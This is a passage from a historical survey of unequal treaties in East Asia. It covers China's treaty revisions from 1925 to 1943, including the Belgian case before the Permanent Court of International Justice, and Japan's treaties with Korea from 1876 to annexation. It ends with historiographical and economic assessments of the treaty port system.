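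By then, Chinese protesters had made the privileges harder to keep. On 30 May 1925, police in Shanghai's International Settlement, commanded by a British officer, fired on a crowd protesting the killing of a Chinese worker at a Japanese-owned cotton mill, and killed about a dozen people. Strikes spread through the city and beyond. On 23 June, British and French forces at Canton shot dead more than fifty marchers, and workers there and in Hong Kong began a strike and a boycott of British trade that lasted until October 1926.

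The Beijing government asked the powers to revise their treaties with China on 24 June 1925, less than four weeks after the Shanghai shootings. They answered that any change would depend on whether China was able and willing to meet its obligations. But the tariff conference opened in Beijing that October, and on 19 November it adopted a resolution on customs duties. According to the communiqué in the US State Department's *The American Delegation to the Secretary of State* (1925), the foreign delegates recognised China's right to tariff autonomy and agreed that its own tariff law should take effect on 1 January 1929. China agreed to abolish likin by the same date. The resolution was meant to be part of a treaty, but the conference never produced one because the government in Beijing collapsed the following spring.

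The boycott hit Britain hardest. In December 1926 the British government urged the other powers to drop their demand that China first reform under foreign supervision, and to accept tariff autonomy as soon as China had drawn up a national tariff. By then the Nationalist army, advancing north from Canton, had reached the Yangtze River. In early January 1927, crowds took over the British concessions at Hankou and Jiujiang, districts on the river that Britain leased and governed. Within weeks Britain agreed to give up both.

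Britain also sent thousands of troops to defend Shanghai, where British investment was far larger. Strikes and crowds could make Britain abandon a small concession hundreds of miles upriver, but they could not make it close its courts in China.

### Changed circumstances and the Belgian treaty

Late in 1925 the Beijing government was still asking all the powers together to revise their treaties. In 1926 it began taking up treaties one at a time as they reached the end of a ten-year period. France and Japan agreed to negotiate and then stalled, but Belgium at first refused to accept that China could end their treaty.

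Article 46 of China's 1865 treaty with Belgium let Belgium propose changes every ten years. If Belgium proposed none, the treaty continued for another ten. On 16 April 1926, China gave notice that all the treaty's provisions would end on 27 October, when the current ten-year period ran out. *China's Termination of Unequal Treaties* (Woolsey 1927), an editorial in an American law journal, prints the article and the notes that the two governments exchanged.

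Belgium answered that only Belgium could invoke Article 46, and the wording plainly supported this. Even Belgium could only open negotiations under the article, so China was claiming a stronger right than the treaty gave to either side. China replied that a clause only one party could use was an example of the inequality it was complaining about. That was a good reason to change the treaty, but it did not show that the treaty had expired.

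The two governments nearly agreed on a temporary arrangement. China offered mutual most-favoured-nation treatment if they replaced the treaty within six months. Belgium wanted the right to renew the arrangement every six months without limit, which would have let it keep most of its old benefits while the talks continued. China declared the treaty terminated on 6 November and ordered officials to protect Belgians and their property.

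China's broader argument rested on the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), which holds that a treaty binds only while the basic circumstances in which the parties made it still exist. If a state promised to supply a neighbour's fortress and an earthquake then destroyed the fortress, few people would say that the supplies must continue. China pointed to sixty years of political, social and commercial change, and claimed support from Article 19 of the League Covenant.

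The difficulty is who decides whether circumstances have changed enough. If each state decides for itself, it can escape any treaty it dislikes, but if the other party must agree, the doctrine adds nothing to ordinary negotiation. A court could decide, but China did not want one to rule on its dispute with Belgium. It told Belgium on 16 November that equality between states was a political question, not one for judges, and that any appeal should go to the League's Assembly.

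Belgium could sue without China's consent because both countries had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague over disputes about treaties. Phillips (1926), in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Phillips) to the Secretary of State*, reported on 23 November that Belgium was preparing to do so, and Belgium filed three days later. It attached the report of the Commission on Extraterritoriality, which gave the judges recent evidence, signed by China's representative, that Chinese courts were not ready.

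On 8 January 1927 Max Huber, president of the Permanent Court of International Justice, ordered temporary protection for Belgians in China. In the *Order Made on January 8th, 1927* (1927), he reasoned that money could not make good the loss of some rights under Belgium's treaty with China if the court later found the treaty still in force. Under the order, Chinese police could arrest a Belgian for a crime only through a consul, and Belgians' cases before the Chinese authorities were to be heard in modern courts under modern codes. Huber did not decide whether the court had jurisdiction over the dispute.

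*Unshackled?* (2026), from All Souls College, Oxford, summarises research by Lucas Tse, a fellow there, on how China's lawyers dealt with the case. On 9 November 1926 Wellington Koo, China's foreign minister, chaired a committee to plan a response. Koo had spent years arguing for a world court with authority over states, but now had to argue that the court had no authority over China. His vice-chairman, Wang Chung-hui, was also a deputy judge of the court. Wang first wanted China to stay away and challenge the court's competence. He changed his mind because the court depended on states obeying it, and defiance would weaken the international law China was relying on.

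The committee could find no legal route to equality. The powers could block any motion in the League's Assembly, the court was unlikely to rule for China, and the doctrine of changed circumstances had no procedure for applying it. Woolsey also noted that all but two of the judges who would hear the case came from countries with interests in China similar to Belgium's. Tse concludes that every peaceful remedy needed the consent of the states whose privileges were at stake. He contrasts China with Turkey, which ended its own system of foreign jurisdiction in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, after winning a war. The only legal supervision Turkey accepted was a few European advisers, whom it chose and who could observe its courts but not overrule them.

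The committee agreed that China should appear in court, but China never did. Belgium reopened negotiations early in 1927 and asked the court to lift the protective measures and postpone the case. It signed a new treaty on 22 November 1928 and withdrew its suit on 13 February 1929, two days before China's written defence was due. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1929) recorded that China had taken no step in the proceedings.

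Tse's argument explains well why China could not have won a ruling, but it does less to explain why Belgium gave up a case it had every prospect of winning. A judgment would not have protected Belgian merchants from a boycott or made Chinese officials cooperate with Belgian consuls. China's denunciation of the treaty in November 1926 also meant that Belgium had to find a way to recover its rights, whereas previously China had to persuade Belgium to negotiate.

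### The tariff treaties of 1928–30

The Nationalists captured Beijing in June 1928 and governed from Nanjing. On 25 July, the United States signed a tariff treaty with them, which amounted to recognising their government. The treaty annuls all earlier limits on Chinese duties and accepts "complete national tariff autonomy", on condition that neither country discriminates against the other's trade (US State Department, *Treaty Series No. 773*). The two countries exchanged ratifications the following February (US Statutes at Large, *Tariff Relations Treaty*, 1929). Eleven European states signed similar agreements before the end of 1928.

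Britain signed on 20 December. The notes attached to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between His Majesty and the President of the Chinese Republic* (1929) put some limits on the freedom that the treaty granted:

- For at least a year, duties on British goods would not exceed the rates provisionally agreed at the Beijing tariff conference in 1926.
- China would end likin and other inland taxes on imports as soon as possible.
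- Goods crossing China's land frontiers would lose their lower rates, including the three-tenths discount on imports from Burma.

China's foreign minister, C. T. Wang, warned that he would raise the matter if Britain's dominions discriminated against Chinese residents. Miles Lampson, the British minister, replied only that he had taken note. As in 1858, the English text would prevail if it differed from the Chinese.

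The new tariff came into force on 1 February 1929, with rates from 7.5 to 27.5 per cent. Japan, whose cotton goods exporters had the most to lose, did not sign a treaty until May 1930, and it secured China's promise to keep duties on some of Japan's main exports fixed for up to three years. China abolished likin at the start of 1931 and introduced a second tariff with a top rate of 50 per cent.

Customs receipts nearly doubled between 1928 and 1929, and by 1931 they were about three times the 1928 level. These figures are in silver, which lost half its value against gold over the same years, so the gain was much smaller for paying foreign debts. But silver had fallen only a little by the end of 1929, so higher duties probably account for most of that year's increase. Customs became the Nationalist government's largest source of revenue, although foreign creditors still had first claim on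 the receipts.

Belgium, Italy, Denmark, Portugal and Spain went further in 1928 and agreed in principle to give up their courts as well, but they attached conditions. Belgium's promise depended partly on what other powers did and, as Brang points out, was also tied to the opening of China's interior to foreign residents and capital. He finds the same exchange in many of China's new treaties up to 1946 and sees it as a form of informal empire. The jurist Zhou Gengsheng made a similar criticism at the time, calling the equality of the new treaties a veil for foreign economic power. Others on the nationalist right feared an "alien invasion" of the countryside.

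The terms resembled those of Britain's 1894 treaty with Japan. But Japan had kept foreigners from owning land and had a stable government to regulate them by the time it opened its interior, so Chinese critics had more reason to worry than Japanese critics had. Still, foreigners were much easier to regulate under Chinese law than under consular jurisdiction, and China could hardly expect them to accept its courts everywhere while confining them to the ports.

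### The jurisdiction talks of 1929–31

The powers with the most residents in China kept their courts there. In April 1929 the Nationalist government asked Britain, the United States, France and several others to give them up. The United States replied in August, citing the commission's 1926 report. It said that China had not substantially carried out the commission's recommendations and still lacked independent courts that could do justice between Chinese and foreign litigants.

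On 28 December 1929 China unilaterally declared that foreigners would come under Chinese law from 1 January 1930. Britain replied that it was willing to treat that date as the start, in principle, of a gradual transition. The British and American courts stayed open, and the government in Nanjing did not try to close them.

China made more progress through negotiation than it had through the declaration. By June 1931 Lampson and C. T. Wang had a draft treaty under which Chinese courts would try British subjects everywhere except Shanghai, where Britain would keep jurisdiction over them for ten years, and Tianjin, where it would do so for five. American negotiators were working on similar terms. The talks lapsed after the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria on 18 September, and in December China suspended the rules it had drawn up for trying foreigners.

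### Denunciation or patient revision

Tang Chi-hua, a Taiwanese historian, argues in *被“废除不平等条约”遮蔽的北洋修约史(1912~1928)(修订本)* that revising the treaties did much more to restore China's rights than the campaign to abolish them. This contradicts the popular Chinese account, in which mass protest and the Nationalists' determination to abolish the treaties defeated the powers, while the governments in Beijing achieved little.

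According to Tang, the Beijing government resolved soon after the republic began in 1912 that any new treaty must give both sides equal rights. In 1926 it could offer Belgium its agreements with Germany, Austria, Finland and Chile as models. It also worked out the method of renegotiating each treaty as its term ended. Tang says the Nationalists made full use of this method after 1928 without admitting that it came from the Beijing government.

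The dates support him. According to the *Directory and Chronicle*, the Spanish treaty reached the end of its term in May 1927, the Portuguese in April 1928, and the Italian and Danish in June 1928. The Nationalists had new treaties with all four countries by the end of 1928. The tariff of February 1929 also drew heavily on work done in Beijing. It used the rates discussed at the conference there and came into force only a month after the date the conference had set.

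Patience gained China very little between 1902 and 1925. The powers became more willing to negotiate once boycotts were hurting their trade and a Nationalist army was marching north. Belgium resumed negotiations in the same month that Britain lost control of its concession at Hankou. Beijing also acted unilaterally. It denounced the Belgian and Spanish treaties, and in early 1927 it dismissed Francis Aglen, the British head of its customs service, because he would not collect a surtax that not all the powers had approved.

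The Nationalists were less radical than their slogan. Ku notes that they never argued that inequality made a treaty void. They wanted new treaties, and from 1924 they offered most-favoured-nation status to any country that gave up its privileges voluntarily. When they acted alone in December 1929, the main foreign courts survived. Denouncing treaties worked against Belgium, which had few means of defending its position in China, but failed against Britain and the United States. Tang is persuasive about who designed the method, but it needed pressure, much of which came from strikers and Beijing's Nationalist enemies.

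### The treaties of January 1943

Japan attacked the United States and Britain in December 1941, which made China their ally. By April 1942 both governments were inclined to give up their privileges in China soon, partly to encourage China at a difficult point in the war, and they agreed to act in parallel. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, wrote in August that conditions might not be ideal but a much better occasion was unlikely to come soon.

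Britain and the United States signed separate treaties with China on 11 January 1943. They gave up their courts in China, their part in governing the international settlements at Shanghai and Xiamen, and the right to station troops in Beijing under the settlement that followed the Boxer rising. Britain also returned its remaining concessions at Tianjin and Canton. British and American ships lost their special rights on China's rivers and along its coast.

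Few of these changes had immediate effect, because Japan occupied Shanghai and most of the other ports. Two days earlier, Japan had promised to surrender its own privileges to the Chinese government it sponsored in Nanjing, which both Allies refused to recognise.

The treaties protected property that British and American owners already held in China, and postponed a full commercial treaty until after the war. Some foreign jurisdiction continued. In May 1943 China agreed that American military courts would try members of the American forces in China for crimes committed there. Other countries, including France, Portugal and the Netherlands, kept their legal claims until they signed their own treaties, which all of them had done by 1947.

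China had also asked Britain for the New Territories, the mainland district that Britain had leased in 1898 to enlarge Hong Kong. Britain refused to discuss the request during the war, but China signed the treaty anyway and reserved the right to raise the question later. The lease ran until 1997, when Britain returned all of Hong Kong. Portugal gave up Macao in 1999.

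## Japan's treaties with Korea

Japan spent forty years getting rid of its own unequal treaties, but it also imposed them on others. In 1876, it obtained the right to try Japanese subjects in Korea, at a time when British consuls still tried British subjects in Yokohama. Japan kept its own courts in Korea and China after the Western courts in Japan closed in 1899, and it annexed Korea in 1910.

### The *Un'yo* incident

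Korea's Joseon dynasty had long confined Japanese traders to a walled compound at Pusan (Busan) and refused treaties with Western states. In 1868 Japan's new imperial government wrote to Korea to announce itself, using a character for "emperor" that the Koreans reserved for China's ruler. Korea refused the letter. By 1873 some Japanese leaders wanted to provoke a war over the insult, but Okubo Toshimichi, Iwakura Tomomi and Ito Hirobumi, just back from the West, stopped them.

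On 20 September 1875 a small Japanese warship, the *Un'yo*, sent a boat towards Ganghwa Island, which guards the approach to Seoul. Korean batteries fired on it. The ship silenced them the next day, and the day after that its men landed on a nearby island, looted a fortress town and razed it. Japan's government then published a report from the captain claiming that he had been looking for drinking water, that his ship was flying the Japanese flag when the Koreans fired, and that all the fighting took place on one day. According to Kim's *Revisiting the Origin of Modern Korea-Japan Relations* (2023), the captain's original report, which came to light in 2002, shows that these claims were false.

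Kim also argues that Ito and others in Tokyo knew of the plan beforehand. His main evidence is a memorandum on compensation by the French jurist Gustave Boissonade, which he dates to nine days before the clash. But earlier scholars read the date as 31 September, which does not exist, so Boissonade may have written it after news of the clash arrived. A biography of the statesman Yamagata Aritomo, which mentions a secret navy order to attack, is better evidence.

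### A show of force

In February 1876 Kuroda Kiyotaka and Inoue Kaoru reached Ganghwa with six ships. Kuroda entered the fortress with 400 soldiers, and the Japanese mounted four Gatling guns at the meeting place. He warned the Korean negotiator, Sin Heon, that tens of thousands of troops might land if the talks went badly.

The threat was mostly bluff. The Japanese pretended to have 4,000 men but had 809, and they anchored their ships at a distance to hide how weak they were. Kuroda had instructions to withdraw to the Japanese island of Tsushima if the talks failed. A finance official had warned the previous summer that a war could bankrupt the government. Sin could not know any of this, and China was also advising Korea to open its ports.

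The two sides signed the Treaty of Ganghwa on 26 February. Its main terms, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Peace and Friendship between the Empire of Japan* and Korea, were as follows:

- Article I declared Korea an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan.
- Articles IV and V opened Pusan and two other ports, where Japanese subjects could lease land and build.
- Article VII let any Japanese sailor survey the Korean coast.
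- Article VIII let Japan post an official at each open port to protect its merchants.
- Article X put Japanese residents of the ports who committed offences against Koreans before Japanese authorities, and Koreans who committed offences against Japanese subjects before Korean ones.
- Article XII made the treaty perpetual, and no article set a date for revising it.

Article X applied only in Korea, despite its balanced wording. The treaty did not let Korean officials try Koreans in Japan. Korea's negotiators had asked for officials of both countries to investigate crimes together, which would have been closer to Japan's 1871 treaty with China, but Japan refused.

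Korea won some changes to Japan's draft treaty. The draft included a one-sided most-favoured-nation clause, but the Koreans replied that they would never make treaties with any other country, so the clause would never apply. Japan dropped it, then obtained one in 1883, after Korea had signed a treaty with the United States.

The treaty declared Korea independent, but its word for "independent", *jaju*, could also mean self-governing, and Korean and Chinese officials thought a self-governing state could still pay tribute to China's emperor. Kim argues that Japan's leaders left wording vague when they were weak and enforced their own reading once they were strong.

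### Trade without duties

Japan's trade terms for Korea were harsher than those it had accepted from the West. The *Regulations under Which Japanese Trade Is to Be Conducted in Corea*, agreed in August 1876, charged merchant ships between 1.5 and 5 yen each but set no duties on their cargo. They also allowed rice exports from the open ports. Yun (2019), in *A Historical Study on the Joseon Government's Attempt to Recover the Tariff Autonomy*, describes how Japan's negotiator presented the draft as ordinary international practice and argued that customs houses encouraged corruption. The Korean negotiator, who knew little about modern tariffs, agreed to waive duties on goods for several years.

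Another agreement signed that month let Japanese merchants pay for Korean goods in Japanese coin and trade within ten *li* (about four kilometres) of the landing place at Pusan. According to "The World and Japan" Database's *Appendix to the Treaty of Amity and Friendship*, either government could propose changes on a year's notice. As in Japan's own treaties, this entitled the government only to negotiate the changes.

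In September 1878 Korea set up a customs post at Pusan. It taxed only Korean merchants, at about 15 to 30 per cent of the value of the goods. Japanese traders rioted at the local magistrate's office, and Japan's chargé d'affaires arrived in a warship, which fired its guns and landed marines. Korea stopped collecting the tax before the end of the year.

Japan had an arguable legal case, since Article IX of the treaty barred restrictions on trade and a tax on Korean buyers has much the same effect as an import duty. But Japan used a warship to deny Korea control over customs duties, and that same year it signed a convention with the United States seeking such control for itself. Korea collected no duties at its ports until 1883.

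In Pusan the old compound became a Japanese enclave, for which Japan paid 50 yen a year. *The Question of Foreign Residents in Pusan's Japanese Enclave during the 1880s* (Ishikawa, 2014) finds that the Japanese consul policed the enclave and issued land titles without Korean approval. In 1883 Harry Parkes, Britain's minister to China and Korea, asked Japan to let British subjects live in the enclave. The Japanese minister, Takezoe Shin'ichiro, refused, saying it was more a colony than a foreign enclave. Japan also could not have enforced its rules on British residents there, a problem its officials knew from Yokohama.

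### China's regulations of 1882

Chinese troops put down a soldiers' revolt in Seoul in 1882, and China then took privileges of its own in Korea. John Russell Young, the American minister in Beijing, enclosed a translation in *Mr. Young to Mr. Frelinghuysen*, a dispatch to Washington.

| | Japan, 1876 | China, 1882 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's status | Independent state | Tributary of China |
| Its own subjects accused by Koreans | Its own officials | Its own officials |
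| Koreans accused by its subjects | Korean officials | Korean and Chinese officials together |
| Koreans in its own territory | No provision | Chinese courts |
| Import duties in Korea | None | 5 per cent at land frontier posts |
| Trade beyond the open ports | Ten *li* around Pusan | Two suburbs of Seoul, and buying in the interior with a permit |

China's regulations were in some ways more openly unequal than Japan's treaty. The preamble called them concessions by China to its tributary. The Korean king had no right to ratify them, and future changes needed only the Chinese emperor's approval. For business under the regulations, the king had the same rank as the Chinese official who supervised trade in the northern ports. Korea also had to subsidise a monthly Chinese steamer. Americans, by contrast, had agreed in their 1882 treaty with Korea to pay import duties of 10 or 30 per cent.

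Young noticed that China and Japan both resented extraterritoriality, yet "they compel Corea to grant them the same privilege." His colleague Chester Holcombe thought the United States could answer any future Chinese complaint about American courts by pointing to this. Imposing extraterritoriality on Korea did weaken China's case for objecting to it on principle.

### War with China and the treaty of 1896

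In 1894 Japan used force to impose its own interpretation of Korean independence. After a peasant rebellion led Korea to ask China for troops, Japan sent a larger force uninvited. JACAR's *130th anniversary of the Treaty of peace between Japan and China* (2025) describes how Japan cited the 1876 treaty in demanding that Korea reconsider its ties with China. On 23 July, one week after Britain had agreed to give up its courts in Japan, Japanese troops seized the royal palace in Seoul. Japan installed a new government, which asked Japan to expel the Chinese forces.

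After Japan won the war, China recognised Korea's "full and complete independence" and stopped receiving its tribute under the Treaty of Shimonoseki, printed in Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty of Peace between Japan and China* (1911). The treaty also required a new commercial agreement to replace the mutual one of 1871. China and Japan signed this *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* in Beijing on 21 July 1896. It let Japanese consuls keep their jurisdiction in China but placed Chinese residents of Japan under Japanese courts.

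The Treaty of Shimonoseki had given Japanese subjects the right to build factories in China's treaty ports, and the Western powers received the same right through their most-favoured-nation clauses. A protocol of October 1896, printed with the *Treaty between China and Japan*, added Japanese settlements in the newly opened ports, where the Japanese consul controlled the roads and police. For the next three years, Japan had one-sided consular courts in China while Western states still had them in Japan.

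### From advisers to annexation

Japan still lacked secure control of Korea after defeating China. In 1895 a group of Japanese, led by Japan's minister in Seoul, murdered the queen. The king, Gojong, took refuge in the Russian legation, and Russia became Japan's main rival for influence. Japan went to war with Russia in February 1904 and moved troops into Seoul, although Korea had declared itself neutral.

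| Agreement | What Japan obtained |
|---|---|
| 23 February 1904 | Use of Korean territory for the war and a promise that Korea would take its advice on government |
| 22 August 1904 | Financial and diplomatic advisers of its choice, and consultation before Korea made treaties |
| 17 November 1905 | Control of Korea's foreign relations and a resident-general in Seoul |
| 24 July 1907 | Approval of laws and senior appointments |
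| 12 July 1909 | Control of the courts and prisons |
| 22 August 1910 | Annexation |

The first agreement guaranteed Korea's independence. Korea had to accept advisers chosen by Japan, whose army was in Seoul, whereas Siam had taken its foreign advisers from several countries.

### Was the treaty of 1905 valid?

Korean critics argue that Japan coerced the men who agreed to the protectorate treaty of 1905. Japan posted troops around the palace while Ito pressed the ministers one by one for their answers. The prime minister refused, but five others gave way and the foreign minister signed.

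At the time, international law upheld treaties that a victor forced on a defeated state, but many lawyers thought that threats against the negotiators themselves made a treaty void. In 1906 the French lawyer Francis Rey applied this rule to the 1905 treaty that made Korea a Japanese protectorate. Defenders of the treaty reply that Ito Hirobumi used persuasion and that some Korean ministers thought resistance hopeless. But persuasion is hard to separate from coercion when Japanese soldiers are around the building, and the charge of coercion seems strong.

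The other argument is that Gojong, who had taken the title of emperor in 1897, never ratified the treaty. Defenders answer that a foreign minister and an envoy could conclude many agreements without ratification. That was true of routine agreements, but the defense is less convincing for a treaty that handed over Korea's entire foreign policy.

Neither argument helped Korea at the time. Britain had accepted Japan's control of Korea when the two renewed their alliance in August 1905, and the United States closed its legation in Seoul soon after the treaty. In 1907 Gojong sent envoys to the peace conference at The Hague to protest the treaty. The conference would not admit them because the treaty had given Japan control of Korea's foreign relations. Japan then forced Gojong to abdicate.

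When Japan and South Korea established relations in 1965, they agreed that the treaties of 1910 and earlier were "already null and void". As in 1876, ambiguous wording allowed both governments to sign. South Korea takes the phrase to mean that the treaties were never valid, while Japan takes it to mean that they had been valid but had since lapsed.

### How the Western courts in Korea closed

Western consular courts in Korea closed in 1910 because Japan declared that Korea's treaties with other states had ended. Britain had held consular jurisdiction there since 1883. Westerners now went before Japanese-run courts, and the last foreign settlements were gone by 1913. Japan promised to keep the existing customs duties for ten years. Koreans gained no authority over the courts or the duties.

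Kayaoglu lists sixteen countries where British extraterritoriality ended. In eleven of them, including Korea, it ended after another state occupied the country or made it a protectorate. In the other five, including Japan, Siam and China, it ended by negotiation. The powers would give up their consular courts to a government they recognised as civilised, even if that government was foreign to the country.

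### Why Japan became a treaty power

Japan imitated the West in 1876. Kim compares Kuroda's expedition to Commodore Perry's and thinks the display mattered more to the Japanese government than the terms did. It impressed former samurai who wanted a war, and the crisis over the *Un'yo* had already given the government an excuse to shelve a reform that its rivals were demanding. This explains why Japan gave up the most-favoured-nation clause so easily, but not why it sent a warship to Pusan two years later to protect its trade.

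Kayaoglu offers a different explanation, that extraterritoriality was a privilege of "civilised" states. He writes that Japan effectively imposed its jurisdiction in China and Korea only after it had joined that group by being freed from extraterritoriality itself, and cites a similar argument by the political scientist Shogo Suzuki. The dates do not fit, because Japan obtained its courts in Korea in 1876 and its one-sided courts in China in 1896. More plausibly, Japan took such privileges partly to prove that it belonged among the civilised powers. Parkes wrote in 1875 that Japan hoped to raise its reputation as "a champion of progress in the East". But China took much the same privileges in 1882 by appealing to Korea's old status as a tributary, without trying to meet any European standard.

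Japan's fear of Russia and China explains the wars of 1894 and 1904 better than the treaty of 1876. In 1873 Okubo and his allies had given the Russian threat as a reason to leave Korea alone, and a border treaty with Russia in 1875 made it easier for Japan to act there. Security concerns also explain the protectorate better than the annexation of 1910, since by then Japan had beaten Russia and already controlled Korea's army and diplomacy.

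Japan also had the same commercial motives as other treaty powers. In 1893 the three open ports in Korea had 8,048 Japanese residents, compared with 920 Chinese and 730 other foreigners. Japanese merchants there wanted low duties and their own judges, as British merchants did in Yokohama, and the end of the Western courts in Japan gave them no reason to change their position.

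## How historians and economists judge the treaty port system

Scholars disagree about how much the host states shaped the treaty port system and whether the people of those states gained or lost from it. Historians have mostly argued about the first question, using diplomatic papers. Economists have tried to answer the second with grain prices, trade figures and counts of factories.

### National humiliation

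In the official Chinese account, the Opium War began a century of national humiliation. *Modernisation And China's 'Century Of Humiliation'* (Keller and Shiue, 2021) quotes a 2021 speech in which Xi Jinping said foreign powers had gradually reduced China to "a semi-colonial, semi-feudal society". Wang Jianlang's *Unequal Treaties and China* describes the country's modern diplomacy as a long struggle to end the treaties.

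This reading rests on undisputed facts. China lost wars, paid indemnities, ceded land and could not try most foreigners. Scholars disagree about how much of China's later trouble these losses explain. Keller and Shiue point out that domestic civil wars, such as the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, killed far more people than the Opium War, perhaps a thousand times as many. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames foreigners for most of China's suffering in the nineteenth century, but it does not answer the complaint about sovereignty, because that complaint does not depend on how many people died.

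Dong Wang argues in *China's Unequal Treaties* that rival Chinese parties kept retelling the history of the treaties to build national unity and support their own claims to rule. Her argument explains why the account of the treaties as a national humiliation became so prominent, though that account may still be accurate.

### Fairbank and joint rule

In the 1950s, the American historian John King Fairbank instead described the treaty system as "synarchy", or joint rule. The Qing emperors were Manchus who had conquered China and governed it together with Chinese officials. Fairbank thought they dealt with Westerners similarly, giving them a share in running the places where they traded. The Maritime Customs Service, which had a British head but collected revenue for Beijing, is the obvious example.

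Lam (2024), in *The Gentle Civilizer of the Far East*, also summarises Fairbank's theory of what the treaties replaced. Rulers in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere sent tribute to the Chinese emperor, who confirmed their right to rule. The emperor saw his empire as responsible for the whole civilised world, rather than as one state among many. In this account, the tributary system came into conflict with the European system of separate sovereign states in 1842 and was defeated.

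Lam objects that this interpretation makes China too passive and 1842 too important. He compares the Chinese and English texts of the treaties and finds that they gave different accounts of the First Opium War and its results, which let each side keep its own view of the world for a time. The Qing drew on their experience of managing the Inner Asian frontier. Lam places the real break in 1860, when the Convention of Beijing forced the dynasty into an openly subordinate position.

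He explains persuasively how the court saw the early treaties, but the Chinese wording gave it little protection in practice, because in 1858 Britain required that the English text prevail wherever the two differed. Joint rule also describes the staffing of the treaty port institutions better than their control. After the revolution of 1911, foreign consuls chose the Chinese judges of Shanghai's Mixed Court, and the customs service held China's revenue for the country's foreign creditors.

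### Informal empire

In 1953 two British historians, John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, argued that the territory Britain ruled was only part of its empire. Britain preferred to open other countries to its trade without governing them, and annexed territory when that failed. On this reading, the treaty ports were a less expensive alternative to a colony.

The idea can become too broad, since every strong trading state influences its partners. Jürgen Osterhammel, a German historian of China, defined it more narrowly in 1986. Under his definition, the stronger state avoids direct rule but can in effect veto policies that threaten its interests, and it relies on local people who cooperate with it.

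A good test of informal empire is whether foreign powers could veto a state's policies. By that test, the term describes China in the 1910s reasonably well but Japan in the 1880s poorly. China could not raise its import duties before 1929 without the treaty powers' consent, and when it tried to impose a surtax early in 1927, the British head of its own customs service refused to collect it. Japan could not raise its duties freely either, but the powers did not stop it from building an army, rewriting its laws or, for forty years, keeping foreign merchants out of the interior.

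In *Coercive Commerce*, Kent (2024) argues that the commercial treaties and the regulations that grew out of them changed how Qing officials governed, because the needs of capital came to shape their decisions. This helps explain why the Qing kept adapting their administration to foreign trade even when no fleet was threatening them. It does less to explain the treaties' terms, since merchants also traded in countries that kept their own courts.

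### How much the host states shaped the terms

Treaty ports once seemed a minor part of imperialism, but Hoare writes in a review of *Treaty Ports in Modern China* (2024) that interest in them has revived. Much of the newer work gives Asian officials a larger role.

In *Negotiating with Imperialism* (2004), Michael Auslin argues that the Tokugawa shogunate's diplomats used negotiation to defend Japan's interests, rejecting the old view that they were incompetent. He also argues that Western diplomats had less power over them than the presence of Western warships would suggest.

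The choice of Yokohama and the five-year delay in opening Osaka and Hyogo limited where foreigners could go. The treaties of 1858 named Kanagawa, a busy town on the main road between Edo and Kyoto, as the port. The shogunate instead built it across the bay at Yokohama, a fishing village where it could more easily keep foreigners away from travellers. Foreign diplomats protested, but their merchants liked the deeper harbour and moved in. Such bargaining did not save Japan's higher tariff.

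Pär Cassel's *Grounds of Judgment* (2012) argues that extraterritoriality was shaped partly by Asian precedents and institutions. Qing law already treated some groups separately. Manchu soldiers and their families lived in garrisons under their own officers, and special magistrates handled disputes between them and Chinese civilians. Officials used to this arrangement did not see leaving British sailors to a British consul as a surrender of sovereignty.

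Qing practice made extraterritoriality easier to accept, but China did not simply grant foreigners their own law, because British traders had been working to escape Chinese courts well before the treaties. George Staunton, who worked for the East India Company at Canton, published the first English translation of the Qing penal code in 1810. *Jurisdictional Politics in Canton and the First English Translation* (2023) shows that he presented legal accommodation at the port as a one-sided concession by the Qing, who had relaxed their severe laws, and left out the Company's own part in making jurisdiction there unstable.

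The Qing also claimed authority over Chinese people abroad. Carrai (2025), in *China Unbounded*, describes how officials used Western ideas of nationality and jurisdiction to protect emigrants, ending in the Nationality Law of 1909. Under that law, the child of a Chinese father was Chinese wherever the child was born. Her evidence suggests that the dynasty did not merely submit to international law. But a claim to emigrants' loyalty gave the Qing much less power over them than courts abroad would have. Chinese consuls generally could not try anyone, except in Korea and, before the war of 1894–95, in Japan.

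### Did the treaties protect China?

In his 2024 chapter *China in the age of unequal treaties*, Ronald C. Po of the London School of Economics asks how far the treaties helped the Qing deter foreign aggression and preserve their sovereignty. The chapter appears in an Oxford University Press book on states that escaped colonisation.

The treaty port system could plausibly have helped weaker states stay independent. Most-favoured-nation clauses gave every treaty power access to the same ports, so each had a reason to stop a rival from annexing them. Customs revenue also paid for arsenals and ships. Burma and Vietnam, which each faced one dominant European power, lost their independence in the same decades.

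The record of deterrence is poor, though. Russia took a huge area north and east of Manchuria between 1858 and 1860, while the powers were negotiating the second round of treaties. France fought China over Vietnam in 1884–85, Japan took Taiwan in 1895, and Germany seized a port in Shandong in 1897. Where the powers held back, their rivalry may have mattered more than the treaties.

### The reply to the revisionists

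Critics answer that this newer work understates coercion, because a government can bargain skilfully over an agreement it is not free to refuse. The shogunate could choose the site of a port but could not safely refuse to open one. Siam's ministers could settle how many ships had to call before a British consul arrived, but not whether he would have a court. Negotiating records contain much more about the points that were open to discussion than about those that were not.

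Tse extends the criticism to the 1920s. In his account, China had won formal equality in the new international institutions, but that formal standing became the means of denying it equality in substance. China's seat in the League and its able lawyers alone therefore do not show whether it was treated as an equal.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The description of Cassel's book calls extraterritoriality a "springboard for foreign domination", and evidence that Asian officials understood their position does not show that they liked it. The revisionists better explain why the terms differed from one country to another. Naval power remains the best explanation for why all of these countries signed such terms within two decades.

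### What Japan gained from trade

Japan's opening to trade is unusually helpful to economists because it was abrupt. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) estimates that Japan would have needed at most 8 to 9 per cent more national income in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed by trading.

Their method values Japan's trade at the prices people paid before the country opened. Suppose that a bale of silk cost 100 in closed Japan and a bale of cotton cloth cost 50, while abroad one bale of silk bought three of cloth. Japan exports one bale of silk, worth 100 at home, and gets cloth that would have cost 150. The gain is at most 50. It is probably less, because farmers must give up other crops to produce more silk, and at the old prices those crops were worth at least as much as the extra silk. For all goods together, the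 rule is:

gain from trade ≤ imports at the old prices − exports at the old prices

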